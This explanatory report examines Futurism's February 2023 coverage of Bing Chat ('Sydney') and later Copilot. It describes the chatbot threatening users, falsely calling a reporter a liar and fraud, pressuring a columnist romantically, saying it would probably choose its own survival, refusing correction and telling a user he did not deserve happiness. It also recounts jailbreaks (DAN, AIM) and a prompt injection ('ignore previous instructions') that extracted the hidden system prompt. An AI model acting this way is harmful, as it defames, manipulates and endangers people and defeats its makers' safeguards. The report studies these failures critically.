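# Jon Christian and Futurism's coverage of chatbot misbehavior, including Bing's "Sydney"

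## Who is Jon Christian, and what was his part in Futurism's chatbot coverage?

Jon Christian is an American journalist who edits and assigns stories at Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York. In February 2023 the site ran a series of articles about Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine and later renamed Copilot. Some early users got threats, false accusations and claims of consciousness from the chatbot, which sometimes gave its name as Sydney. Futurism's writers treated these exchanges as evidence about whether such products were fit to release.

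Futurism is a small outlet. It started in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, and the media company Recurrent Ventures bought it in 2021. In a short autobiography on the site, Christian describes the job there as editing, assigning and scouting, with some writing. Much of the daily work is collaborating on reporting and commentary published under colleagues' names. Before Futurism, Christian wrote for outlets including the Boston Globe, Vice, Wired, Slate and the Atlantic.

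Christian explains this interest in the subject most clearly in the same autobiography, which describes a growing interest, over several years, in "how AI is shaping the future of media, the web, and information itself." Christian does not mention machine consciousness there, or when a company should release a chatbot. The text is undated and written in the present tense, so it may describe Christian's interests some time after the Bing episode.

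Christian was most likely Futurism's executive editor in 2023. An undated version of the site's *About Us* page gives Christian that title and lists Victor Tangermann as senior editor and Noor Al-Sibai and Maggie Harrison as staff writers. The list is from 2021 or later, because Recurrent Ventures already owned the site, and from before Harrison began signing as Maggie Harrison Dupré, the name on her more recent articles. Both details fit 2023, but neither confirms the year.

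Mathew Ingram recounts that just before Bing Chat appeared, Futurism was reporting that the technology site CNET had quietly published articles written with AI, many containing errors and some plagiarized. Futurism's Frank Landymore takes credit for breaking the story.

### Who signed the articles

Tangermann, Harrison Dupré and Al-Sibai signed most of Futurism's articles about Bing's chatbot. Christian's name is hard to find on any of them, but it appears on one chatbot article from the same year, "Amazing 'Jailbreak' Bypasses ChatGPT's Ethics Safeguards." A jailbreak is a request worded so that a chatbot gives answers its maker meant it to refuse. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Jailbroken* (2023), a research paper on why safety training fails, cites the article and credits it to Christian alone.

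The article probably dates from the first days of February 2023. That week, Tangermann mentioned in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* that Futurism had covered a different workaround over the weekend, in which the user tells ChatGPT to get its mandatory warning out of the way and start breaking rules. Christian's is the only earlier jailbreak article that Tangermann links to, so it is very likely the one mentioned. If so, Christian was writing about how easily users could get around OpenAI's restrictions at about the time Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. But the article was about ChatGPT, and reading it as a judgment on Bing would be a stretch.

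The claim in Christian's headline was sound. *Jailbroken* includes tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, on a set of harmful requests. The model gave a forbidden answer 3% of the time when the researchers asked plainly, and 97% of the time when they wrapped the same requests in AIM, a role-play prompt then popular on a website for sharing jailbreaks. The researchers also found that training a model to refuse one kind of trick was not a lasting fix. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, but other methods still worked.

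Tangermann's article is an example of how the site handled this kind of story. Reddit users had found that they could ask ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, for "do anything now," that was free of OpenAI's rules. One version gave the character 35 tokens and took away four for each refusal, with death as the penalty for running out. The article is aggregation, meaning news built mainly on another outlet's report or on public posts. The American broadcaster CNBC had spotted the trick first, and most of the detail comes from Reddit. Tangermann wrote of an "evil alter ego" and a "blackmailed AI," which is anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine as if it had human feelings or intentions. He also warned that DAN's statements were even less reliable than ChatGPT's usual output, and he asked whether OpenAI would ever be able to control the technology before cheering on the mayhem.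 Futurism was already writing about chatbots with this mix of alarm and enjoyment when it published its Bing articles.

It is difficult to say how much of that tone came from Christian. An executive editor ordinarily has a say in which stories a site pursues and how it presents them, and shares responsibility for their accuracy. If Futurism covered Bing's chatbot repeatedly, it is reasonable to infer that Christian thought the subject worth the site's time, or at least did not object. But that does not mean he agreed with the writers' conclusions, since editors publish arguments they do not share.

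Christian was also not the only person at Futurism who could assign or edit a story. The site had a content director, Foster Kamer, and Tangermann edited as well as wrote. Without a note on a particular article, nobody outside the newsroom can tell who commissioned it, reworked the draft or chose the headline. An interview might have explained this, but if Christian gave one about Bing's chatbot in 2023, it is not easy to find. Christian did later share a Futurism byline with Harrison Dupré, on a story about Amazon's AI. For February 2023, it is safest to credit each claim about Bing to the person whose byline is on the story.

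### How Bing Chat worked

Bing Chat ran on a large language model from OpenAI, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of whatever it is given. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes the training. Developers take a sample of the text, perhaps a few paragraphs, and have the model predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then adjust the model's internal parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a great many adjustments, the model predicts well across the whole range of its training text. It also writes fluently and, less predictably, performs well on many tasks that seem to require more than mimicry. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

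Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A likely continuation is often correct, because much of the training text is correct, but the model can produce a false statement just as fluently, which is usually called a hallucination. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reported in *Bing* that Microsoft's own launch demonstration contained some. In it, the chatbot summarized the finances of the clothing company Gap and compared them with those of its competitor Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton later checked the answers and found that many of the figures were invented. For instance, the chatbot gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when they were $2.00.

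Brereton's checking also had a flaw. Brereton complained that the chatbot had criticized a handheld vacuum cleaner for its 16-foot cord when the product had no cord. Willison repeated this, then added a correction noting that a corded version exists with a 16-foot cord.

Companies usually add a second stage of training before releasing a model to the public. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers teach a model which kinds of answer to give. In Willison's summary, human trainers held vast numbers of conversations with the bot and picked out the best responses. This training shapes tone and manners as well as content, and it is much of the reason a chatbot replies like a helpful assistant instead of merely continuing a text.

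Microsoft added web search to the model, whose built-in information stopped at some point in 2021 and so could not include last night's score. In Bing Chat, a user's question could prompt the model to write a search query. Bing ran the query, and the software placed the results in the text from which the model composed its answer, with numbered references to the web pages. The chat window displayed lines such as "Searching for:" above the reply, and Microsoft allowed up to three searches per turn. Search gave the model more recent information, but the model still composed its answer by prediction and could garble what the search had found. The chatbot could also retrieve news stories and social media posts about itself, which mattered in several of the hostile exchanges.

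### The name Sydney

The details about three searches and the 2021 cutoff come from Bing Chat's system prompt, which Microsoft did not intend users to see. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions, written in ordinary language, that a company places before the user's messages to set a chatbot's behavior. Microsoft's began every conversation with Bing Chat. It opened by identifying the chatbot as Bing Chat, "whose codename is Sydney," then listed several dozen rules. Sydney was to introduce itself as Bing, not disclose the name Sydney, and give responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging." It was to turn down requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people and for creative writing on behalf of influential politicians. If a user asked for the rules or tried to change them, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent."

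Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, extracted the rules on February 8, 2023, using prompt injection, which is text that gets a chatbot to disregard or reveal its hidden instructions. Liu told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot answered with the opening of its system prompt, including its code name, and Liu got the rest by asking similar questions.

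Such a simple request could work because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's message as one continuous stretch of text, with no dependable way to tell which part carries the company's authority. A rule against revealing the instructions is part of the same text. It makes a refusal more likely, but a well-chosen message from the user can outweigh it. A jailbreak exploits a similar weakness to get forbidden answers, not necessarily the hidden instructions.

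A chatbot that invents financial figures could also invent a system prompt, so Liu's result needed confirmation. Some came the next day from Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, who posed as an OpenAI developer and asked the chatbot to print the full Sydney document. He asked it not to search the web because Liu's findings were already online and it could have copied them. Willison noted that users who tried other approaches had all obtained effectively the same text, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up each time. According to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to the technology site The Verge on February 14 that the leaked instructions were genuine.

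Sydney was the project's code name, as Eleanor Pringle (2023) explained in Fortune that week. The chatbot used the name because Microsoft's instructions used it in nearly every line. The public soon applied it to the erratic character that seemed to emerge in long or quarrelsome conversations, so headlines about "Sydney" from that month can refer to either the product or the persona.

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on February 7, 2023 (the magazine Dazed gives the same date). Most people could not use it that day because Microsoft admitted users gradually from a waiting list. A few, including Liu and von Hagen, had access within two days. The first larger wave followed about a week after the launch. Willison wrote on February 15 that people from the waiting list had started to get in that week, and the argument over a film's release date that opens Willison's collection of strange conversations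 took place on February 12.

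## What did Bing's chatbot say to users in February 2023?

As people came off the waiting list, they posted many screenshots of strange conversations on Reddit and Twitter, and Futurism wrote up at least seven exchanges in quick succession. Tangermann signed four of the articles and Harrison Dupré one. People outside Futurism had all seven conversations. Each exchange first appeared in a user's post or another outlet's article, so readers can check most of Futurism's accounts against an original.

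All seven exchanges can reasonably be treated as real, with a little less confidence in the one that rests on an anonymous Reddit post. Screenshots are easy to fake, and some reporters were wary of them. The Washington Post, in a report that also ran in The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, could not independently verify several that researchers had posted. The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) explains that verification was hard partly because a chatbot answers the same question differently each time and Microsoft seemed to be changing the product continually. The Verge still thought many of the reports were true, because some came with screen recordings and its own staff had received similar replies. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also reproduced the argument over a film's release date by asking about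 a different film.

### The "I am. I am not" loop

That post was the source of the earliest article. A Reddit user had asked the chatbot whether it believed it was sentient. "I think that I am sentient, but I cannot prove it," it answered, and it claimed to have a subjective experience of being alive that it could not share with anyone. It then wrote that it was Bing but was not, and that it was Sydney but was not, and repeated "I am" and "I am not" for a very long time.

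Futurism wrote that setting off this meltdown "didn't take much," but the Reddit user it quoted said nearly the opposite. The user said the answer came after "a lengthy conversation about the nature of sentience" and that the chatbot would not respond this way to the question out of the blue. Futurism's headline, *Asking Bing's AI Whether It's Sentient Apparently Causes It to Totally Freak Out*, also suggests that the question alone was enough. Readers who asked it without the earlier conversation and got a dull answer might have concluded that the screenshot was fake, even though the user had explained why their results would differ.

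Futurism asked Microsoft about the screenshot, and the company did not dispute it. A spokesperson said Microsoft had announced only a "preview" the week before, expected mistakes, and wanted feedback to help fix them. The spokesperson later added that the chatbot could give unexpected answers for reasons such as "the length or context of the conversation." That explanation supports the Reddit user's account. Futurism added the new statement to the article but left the phrase "didn't take much" unchanged.

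The article is also inconsistent about consciousness. It calls the reality "far more mundane" than a machine questioning its existence and explains that the model generates plausible responses. But it also cites a tweet by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's top researcher, that large neural networks may be "slightly conscious," and ends by raising the unlikely possibility that the technology could become conscious. The loop is poor evidence for that, because a model trained to continue text can produce sentences about inner experience whether or not it has any.

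### The threat to Marvin von Hagen

On February 14, von Hagen, the Munich student who had posted Bing Chat's hidden rules on February 9, asked the chatbot about himself. He had been joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). The chatbot searched the web for his name and found his posts about the rules.

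Von Hagen evidently asked more than once, because the published replies differ. In the exchange that Willison reproduced in full, von Hagen asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot called him curious and intelligent but a potential threat. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, though it said it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, then thanked him for using Bing Chat and added a smiling emoji. In the reply that Time quoted, the chatbot called him "talented, curious and adventurous," and again a potential threat.

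Futurism used a harsher version, which von Hagen had posted with a video. Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* quoted the chatbot calling von Hagen "a threat to my security and privacy," asking him to respect its boundaries and threatening to call the authorities. Von Hagen had also asked whether his survival was more important than the chatbot's. In the current version of the article, the chatbot replies that if it had to choose between the two, it would "probably choose" its own.

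The chatbot's answer was longer than that. By February 15, a blog at Seton Hill University had copied a passage from *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* in which the chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival "as I have a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat." The shorter wording is accurate but incomplete, and it matches the quotation in marvinvonhagen (2023), the student's own Twitter account. Without the reason, the answer sounds more like a will to live and less like a customer service bot giving an absurd justification.

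Tangermann's next article on the chatbot left out more of the sentence's detail. In it, an unnamed engineering student "was told that it would choose its own survival over anybody else's." This version drops the word "probably" and changes a choice between the chatbot and one student into a choice between the chatbot and anyone else.

The line about the authorities was a threat, and so was the conditional promise not to harm von Hagen in the version Willison published. The survival remark was a response to a forced choice that von Hagen had set up, and in it the chatbot did not say it would do anything to him. Tangermann quoted a joke by the investor Marc Andreessen about Sydney's "first death threat" and labeled it tongue-in-cheek, but did not point out that the quoted replies contain no threat to kill anyone.

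### The webcam story and the alter egos

The next two exchanges were closer to fiction, and in both the user had asked for something like it. A member of The Verge's staff got the chatbot to claim that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams. It described co-workers flirting and complaining about their bosses, and boasted that it could turn the cameras on and off without anyone noticing. Tangermann, in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*, reported that the staff member had asked for a "juicy story." *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the user asked for inside gossip about Microsoft. The Verge acknowledged that the user had tried to steer the chatbot in this conversation.

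To his credit, Tangermann mentioned the request in the second sentence and compared the result to a horror film, so an attentive reader would understand that the chatbot had made up a story on demand. The headline, however, has only the claim of spying. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) included a plain caution, missing from Futurism's article, that the chatbot "almost certainly can't do this."

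Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had tried without success to reproduce other people's strange results by copying their prompts. When he asked about von Hagen, the chatbot at first called the student friendly and intelligent, and said that retaliation would be against its rules. Thompson told it to pretend that the rules did not apply. It then wrote several paragraphs about revenge, which vanished before he could take a screenshot.

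In a new session, Thompson was more sympathetic and persuaded the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite. He asked how such an AI would "teach Kevin a lesson," meaning Kevin Liu, the Stanford student who had first extracted the hidden rules. The chatbot replied that the AI might give Liu false information, insult him or hack him back, but added that this would only make things worse. Several messages later, it named the opposite AI Venom. Other characters followed, including one called Fury, in a conversation that Stratechery says lasted a good two hours.

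Futurism simplified this and made the chatbot seem more sinister. It reported that Thompson put the question about Liu to Venom, but he had put it to Sydney, about a hypothetical AI that did not yet have a name. Futurism then wrote that Venom "really start[ed] dishing out about Liu." The quoted lines only describe what Venom might say, that Liu was a bad hacker or had no friends, and Thompson had asked specifically for "false or embarassing information." Futurism also cut the end of that answer, where the chatbot said that these would not be nice things to say.

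### The accusation against Benj Edwards

More seriously, the chatbot falsely accused Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica. Edwards had written on February 10 about the prompt injection that exposed Bing Chat's rules. Four days later he reported that the chatbot "loses its mind" when users show it that article. Gareth Corfield, a journalist at the Telegraph, then discussed the later report with the chatbot.

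The chatbot denied that it had lost its mind or revealed any secrets, and it called Edwards's evidence "fake and doctored." According to Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, the reply then turned from the article to its author. The chatbot said it was accusing Edwards personally of creating a hoax, not accusing Ars Technica of publishing fake news, and it called him "the culprit and the enemy" and "a liar and a fraud." Corfield posted the exchange on Twitter on February 15, and Futurism published Harrison Dupré's article on February 17, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024).

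Harrison Dupré correctly called the accusation baseless. Microsoft had already confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine, which contradicted its chatbot's claim that the prompt injection was a hoax. The chatbot made similar denials to other people. When a Twitter user showed it Willison's collection of its conversations, it said Willison had made up a story to entertain readers.

Harrison Dupré's article goes too far in saying that the chatbot had attacked real people "without any prompting on behalf of the human." Corfield apparently had not asked for an attack on Edwards, an important difference from The Verge, which asked for gossip, and Thompson, who asked for embarrassing information. But the chatbot was replying to a question about an unflattering article. Harrison Dupré calls the question "a fairly simple query" without quoting it, so a reader cannot tell how leading it was.

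### The names given to Avram Piltch

Avram Piltch of the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware got access to Bing Chat on February 16 and published an account of his conversation with it the same day. Of the exchanges Futurism covered, its version of this one differs most from the source.

According to Tom's Hardware, Piltch asked the chatbot, "who has harmed you and what do you want to do about it?" The chatbot answered that it could sue the people who had harmed it for violating its "rights and dignity as an intelligent agent." It said it could also harm them in retaliation, but only if they harmed it first or requested harmful content, and that it preferred not to harm anyone unless necessary. When Piltch asked how it would carry out the harm, it directed him to suicide prevention resources.

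Tangermann's *Bing AI Names Specific Human Enemies, Explains Plans to Punish Them* quotes Piltch as asking "who has marked you." This is probably a copying error, since the chatbot's reply is all about harm. The error matters because Piltch's actual wording implied that somebody had harmed the chatbot, and readers who see "marked" can't tell how much of the grievance was already in the question.

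The chatbot had not named anyone when it talked about lawsuits and retaliation. When Piltch asked again who had harmed it, it began to write about Liu and von Hagen, but the text disappeared before he could capture it. Piltch says he got the names when the chatbot repeated them in answer to a later question, whereas Tangermann wrote that he took a screenshot of them before they disappeared. Tangermann also wrote that the chatbot "quickly changed its mind," but Piltch suggests that some function monitored the chat and removed references to harm or violence.

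Piltch then asked what the chatbot would like to do to Liu. It started to write something like "I'll make him regret it," but that text also vanished, and Piltch says he did not record the exact words. When he asked about both students, it replied that it would do nothing to them because "I am not allowed to harm anyone or anything," but that they should apologize. Tangermann left this answer out. The omission is serious because his headline says the chatbot had plans to punish the two students, while its only complete answer about what it would do to them was a refusal to harm them.

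Tangermann was also right that Piltch did not use prompt injection to get these replies. Piltch tried it once early in the conversation, but the chatbot refused.

Futurism's account left out some of the most telling material in Piltch's. The chatbot told Piltch that Ars Technica was unreliable, citing the media-rating organization Ad Fontes Media, but the Ad Fontes page it linked to rated the site as reliable. It said much the same about the New York Times, which Ad Fontes had given a score of 42.47, where anything above 40 is considered good. Unlike a vow of revenge, these false claims about real publications cited a source and looked like ordinary search results.

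### The complaint about Kevin Roose

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had spent two hours with the chatbot on the evening of February 14. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked about its "shadow self," the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. About an hour in, the chatbot said it was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose said he was happily married. "You're married, but you love me," it replied. Although it helped him choose a rake, it kept returning to the subject of love when he tried to talk about something else.

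After the New York Times published the conversation on February 16, the writer Alex Kantrowitz asked the chatbot for its opinion of it. Tangermann quoted the answer in *Bing AI Responds After Trying to Break Up Writer's Marriage*, from a screenshot Kantrowitz had posted. The chatbot said it had "mixed feelings." It appreciated the chance to show Roose its abilities, but complained that he had violated its privacy by publishing the chat and "exploited and abused me by using me for his own entertainment and profit."

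Tangermann presented this as another example of the chatbot's emotional instability. He did not mention Roose's admission that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. He also missed that the chatbot told Piltch that Roose's article was "a hoax and a fabrication," but told Kantrowitz that the conversation had happened and that Roose had misrepresented it. A person with a grievance would normally remember whether the event took place, so these replies look more like improvised answers to two different questions.

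### What the chatbot could act on

Under its hidden rules, Sydney's "action is limited to the chat box." It could search the web and write text, but it could not call the police, file a lawsuit or hack anyone. The threats to von Hagen and Liu were therefore empty, as Tangermann wrote after Piltch's conversation. Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel at risk because the tool's abilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term."

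Bing's chatbot could end conversations, and it did so with a Washington Post reporter who called it Sydney. It told Thompson that it would end their chat, block him, report him to its developers and forget him. It kept no memory between sessions, so it would have forgotten him anyway.

The chatbot was equally incapable of doing what it described in the webcam story, or anything that Venom or Fury might have done. The danger is that people might believe an invented story, and The Verge worried that the chatbot could become a source of disinformation about Microsoft. Some users might also have taken the sentience loop literally, but it was not aimed at anyone.

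False accusations and emotional pressure are different because they can do harm through words alone. The chatbot told Corfield that Edwards had faked his evidence. Corfield knew the accusation was false, but another user might have believed it, which could have hurt Edwards. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the Washington Post that the chatbot "sometimes defames real, living people," and the Edwards exchange fits that description. The chatbot's pressure on Roose did not persuade him to leave his wife, but he wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

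Naming Liu and von Hagen falls somewhere in between. The chatbot could not physically harm them, but Tangermann argued that it takes little to rile up a mob against someone online. The worry is sensible, but it depends on people taking up the chatbot's grievance, and Tangermann gave no example of this happening.

### How much Futurism reported for itself

All seven articles mainly aggregated material published elsewhere. Three of the exchanges came from Twitter, one from Reddit, and the others from The Verge, Stratechery and Tom's Hardware. None of the articles quotes an interview with the person who had the conversation. Time did interview von Hagen, and reported that his question began as a joke among friends.

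Futurism's own contribution was mostly commentary and its questions to Microsoft about the sentience screenshot. Microsoft responded with two statements. Tangermann reused the one about the "preview" in the article on von Hagen, and correctly told readers that it concerned an earlier outburst. The other, about the length and context of conversations, was not written for Futurism. Microsoft's communications director, Caitlin Roulston, gave The Verge the same text, word for word, when it asked about a range of odd replies. Several of the articles also included an invitation for OpenAI and Microsoft employees to get in touch anonymously, but none of the seven contains information from such a source.

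## Why did the chatbot behave this way, and how much did users provoke it?

Microsoft published a fuller explanation on the night of February 15, 2023, just before Roose's column appeared, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, is mostly a cheerful progress report. Microsoft wrote that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, and that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment," which it had not fully envisioned. It then acknowledged that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft did not mention threats, false accusations or the name Sydney in the post.

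### Microsoft's two causes

The first cause was confusion. Microsoft wrote that in a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Bing, added on Twitter that the model was getting mixed up about who had said what. It would sometimes predict the user's next message instead of replying to the last one, or continue an argument because arguments in text usually continue.

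The second cause was that the model sometimes reflected users' tone, which could lead to what Microsoft called "a style we didn't intend." The company said this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it.

Both causes are plausible for a program that works by continuing text, and they reinforce each other. A rude message makes a rude reply more likely, and that reply becomes part of the text the model continues. After several rounds, most of that text is a quarrel. Parakhin described users doing roughly this on purpose, writing rude or strange things for several turns until the model lost track of the conversation.

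This explanation fits the long conversations well. Roose and Thompson each talked with the chatbot for about two hours, and the sentience loop came after a lengthy discussion. But it fits some of the other exchanges badly, such as those in which von Hagen asked for an honest opinion of himself and Corfield asked about a news article. Nothing in the published parts of those two conversations suggests that the chatbot was responding to rudeness.

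### The cap on conversation length

Microsoft acted on the first cause that Friday, February 17. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per user per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation to keep the model from getting confused.

Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure may understate how common the problem was, because Microsoft said trouble could start at 15 questions, or 30 messages counting replies. More than 1% of conversations probably reached that length, but Microsoft did not publish the share.

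Users disliked the cap, and Microsoft began loosening it within days. It first raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Ordinary searches had counted toward the original daily limit of 50, leaving fewer turns for chat, and Microsoft planned to stop counting them. Windows Central later reported an increase from 10 turns per session and 120 per day to 15 and 150, and on June 1, 2023, Microsoft announced limits of 30 per conversation and 300 per day.

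Microsoft capped the length of conversations despite complaints from its most enthusiastic users, which is some evidence that long conversations were a problem. The cap is weak evidence of why they were, because a short session leaves less text to confuse the model and also less time for a user to set a tone or coax the chatbot into a role. Parakhin said that making people restart their conversations was "not the best way," only the fastest. The first limit was five questions, a third of the 15 in Microsoft's explanation. Microsoft may have wanted a margin of safety, or it may have known of trouble in shorter sessions.

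After later increases to the limit, users could by June hold conversations twice as long as the ones Microsoft had warned about, and nothing on the scale of February's outbursts seems to have followed. If length alone had caused the hostility, it should have come back. Microsoft had changed other things in the meantime. *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced a choice of three tones, "Precise," "Balanced" and "Creative." Parakhin later said that the choice involved different prompts and differently trained models. Long conversations probably exposed a weakness in the February model that would have been less severe in a better-trained one.

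### Was the model missing a stage of training?

Many people wondered why Bing Chat behaved so much worse than ChatGPT when both used OpenAI's technology. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Willison highlighted a theory by the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model without the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used to train ChatGPT, and had rushed its release to get to market before Google. Willison had similar suspicions.

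The theory would explain much of the chatbot's behavior. Developers can teach a model to chat by training it on sample conversations, which it then imitates. But if a conversation drifts away from the samples, the model has had little practice at becoming polite again, and each odd reply makes the next one more likely. RLHF trains the model on replies it has written itself, including the bad ones, so it can discourage hostility directly.

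On March 14, 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the model was behind Bing Chat. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version" of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. His statement did not establish how the companies had trained it.

The claim that the February model had no RLHF is still a guess, though a reasonable one. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about going ahead without further training, which could mean RLHF or something else. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering team for responsible AI, spoke of improving the model's behavior through fine-tuning, a term that covers training on sample conversations and can include RLHF.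 In March, after the trouble, Parakhin mentioned models with RLHF, but this does not show that the February model had none.

### A personality that Microsoft had shaped

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Parakhin said his team had put a lot of effort into shaping the chatbot's personality, which Microsoft's 2023 posts had not mentioned. "It wasn't by accident that Sydney was Sydney," he said. He brought the practice from the Russian company Yandex, where he had worked on a digital assistant called Alice. The team had learned that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge," because that draws people in.

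Parakhin's account makes Microsoft's phrase about an unintended style look incomplete. The company seems to have wanted the chatbot to have some edge and got far more than it wanted. Parakhin did not say that anyone wanted it to threaten people, and it is hard to believe that anyone did. But if Microsoft did want some edge, users were provoking a chatbot that already tended that way, and the contrast with ChatGPT may be partly due to design.

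He also said that the first version of Sydney, which Microsoft released in India, ran on a model that Microsoft had built with Nvidia, and that people there complained of the chatbot "gaslighting" them. If that is right, an unfinished GPT-4 cannot be the whole explanation, because similar behavior came before it. But Parakhin gave the interview three years after the events, and in 2023 he had written that Sydney ran in other markets for a year with no such complaints. His statement about the design is more trustworthy than his memory of the complaints, since it concerns his own team's work and doesn't obviously make Microsoft look better.

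### Search results and stories about machines

Web search better explains whom the chatbot was hostile to than why it was hostile. By searching, the chatbot could connect von Hagen with the leaked rules or respond to Edwards's reporting. According to *Bing Unbound*, when a Reddit user asked it to read an article about extracting its hidden prompt, the chatbot falsely claimed to use a different architecture "immune to such attacks."

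In principle, search could have reinforced the hostility, because every published outburst gave Bing another page to find about a hostile chatbot called Sydney. How much this contributed is unknown. Microsoft did not include search among the causes it gave, and testing the effect would have required comparing the same conversations with search on and off.

Another suggestion was that the model was continuing a familiar story. Its training text would have included a lot of fiction in which a machine resents its makers or wants to be free. When someone asks a chatbot about its shadow self, or who has harmed it, the conversation starts to resemble that fiction, and the model is likely to respond as a machine with a secret grievance. This explanation fits Roose's and Piltch's conversations. Nobody has confirmed it for Sydney, which would be difficult without access to the model and its training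 data. Parakhin's remark about arguments supports the more general idea that the model was following a pattern, whether from science fiction or elsewhere.

### How far users provoked it

Users heavily provoked DAN, the rule-breaking ChatGPT character, by writing the character themselves and revising its instructions whenever ChatGPT stopped following them. A simplified version gave one user a response claiming that the world's leaders were lizards from another dimension. Tangermann reported that ChatGPT sometimes dropped the role if a request was too obvious, and that the fifth version seemed to stop working properly around the time CNBC published its story. Users already had a sixth and a seventh version.

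All of this shows that OpenAI's restrictions were easy to get around, as Tangermann concluded, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT was likely to say such things to somebody who wanted help with an email.

Futurism's 2024 report on Microsoft's Copilot, as Bing Chat was by then called, describes a similar case. Users found that a message treating the chatbot as an all-powerful AI could get it to demand worship and obedience. It told the investor Justine Moore that she was weak and disposable. Microsoft told Futurism that this was "an exploit, not a feature," and said it was adding precautions. That description is fair for the demands for worship, because users had supplied the idea. Futurism compared the new persona with Sydney, but Sydney had sometimes been hostile without such a prompt.

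The webcam story and Thompson's alter egos come next in order of provocation, because those users asked the chatbot for gossip or for an imaginary opposite of itself. Roose also invited dark material, but he didn't ask the chatbot to declare its love for him.

Piltch is a harder case, because he wrote in Tom's Hardware that he had used no workaround. His question assumed a grievance, but he had not told the chatbot to play a character or ignore its rules, and it brought up lawsuits and retaliation on its own. Von Hagen's questions were similarly leading. Corfield did less to provoke it, only bringing up an unflattering article.

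The user who asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing did almost nothing to provoke the chatbot. The film had come out in December 2022, but the chatbot insisted that it was February 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user pointed out the mistake, the chatbot answered, "I'm sorry, but I'm not wrong." It then demanded an apology and said it would end the chat if it didn't get one, according to *Bing Unbound*.

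The original error is easy to understand because the model's built-in information stopped in 2021, so a film from late 2022 could look like a future release. The refusal to accept a correction is more serious, and Microsoft's explanation doesn't account for it well, since the user triggered it without asking 15 questions or taking a hostile tone. Hutchins then got much the same argument by asking about another film, which makes a freak result unlikely. He was looking for the failure, but he used a question that any customer might ask.

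### Do provoked failures count?

In February 2024, after more disturbing Copilot conversations spread online, a Microsoft spokesperson said the behavior was limited to a few prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems." The spokesperson said people using the service as intended would not experience it (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*).

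This argument has some merit. A program that can write fiction can write a villain, so a user who gets one by asking has not learned much. Screenshots posted by people who went looking for Sydney are also a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary users encountered it.

But Microsoft applied the defense too widely. In one of the conversations, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. It first told him that he had a lot to live for, then said that maybe it was wrong and he did not deserve happiness. Fraser said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he had done it. He may well have been testing the chatbot, but a person in real distress could ask the same question, and Copilot could not reliably tell the difference.

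Another user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, said emojis caused extreme pain and asked Copilot not to use them. Copilot used one, apologized, did it three more times, and said it did not care whether the user lived or died. Asking a chatbot not to use emojis is not an attempt to get past its safety systems, though the request was unusual and may have been a trap.

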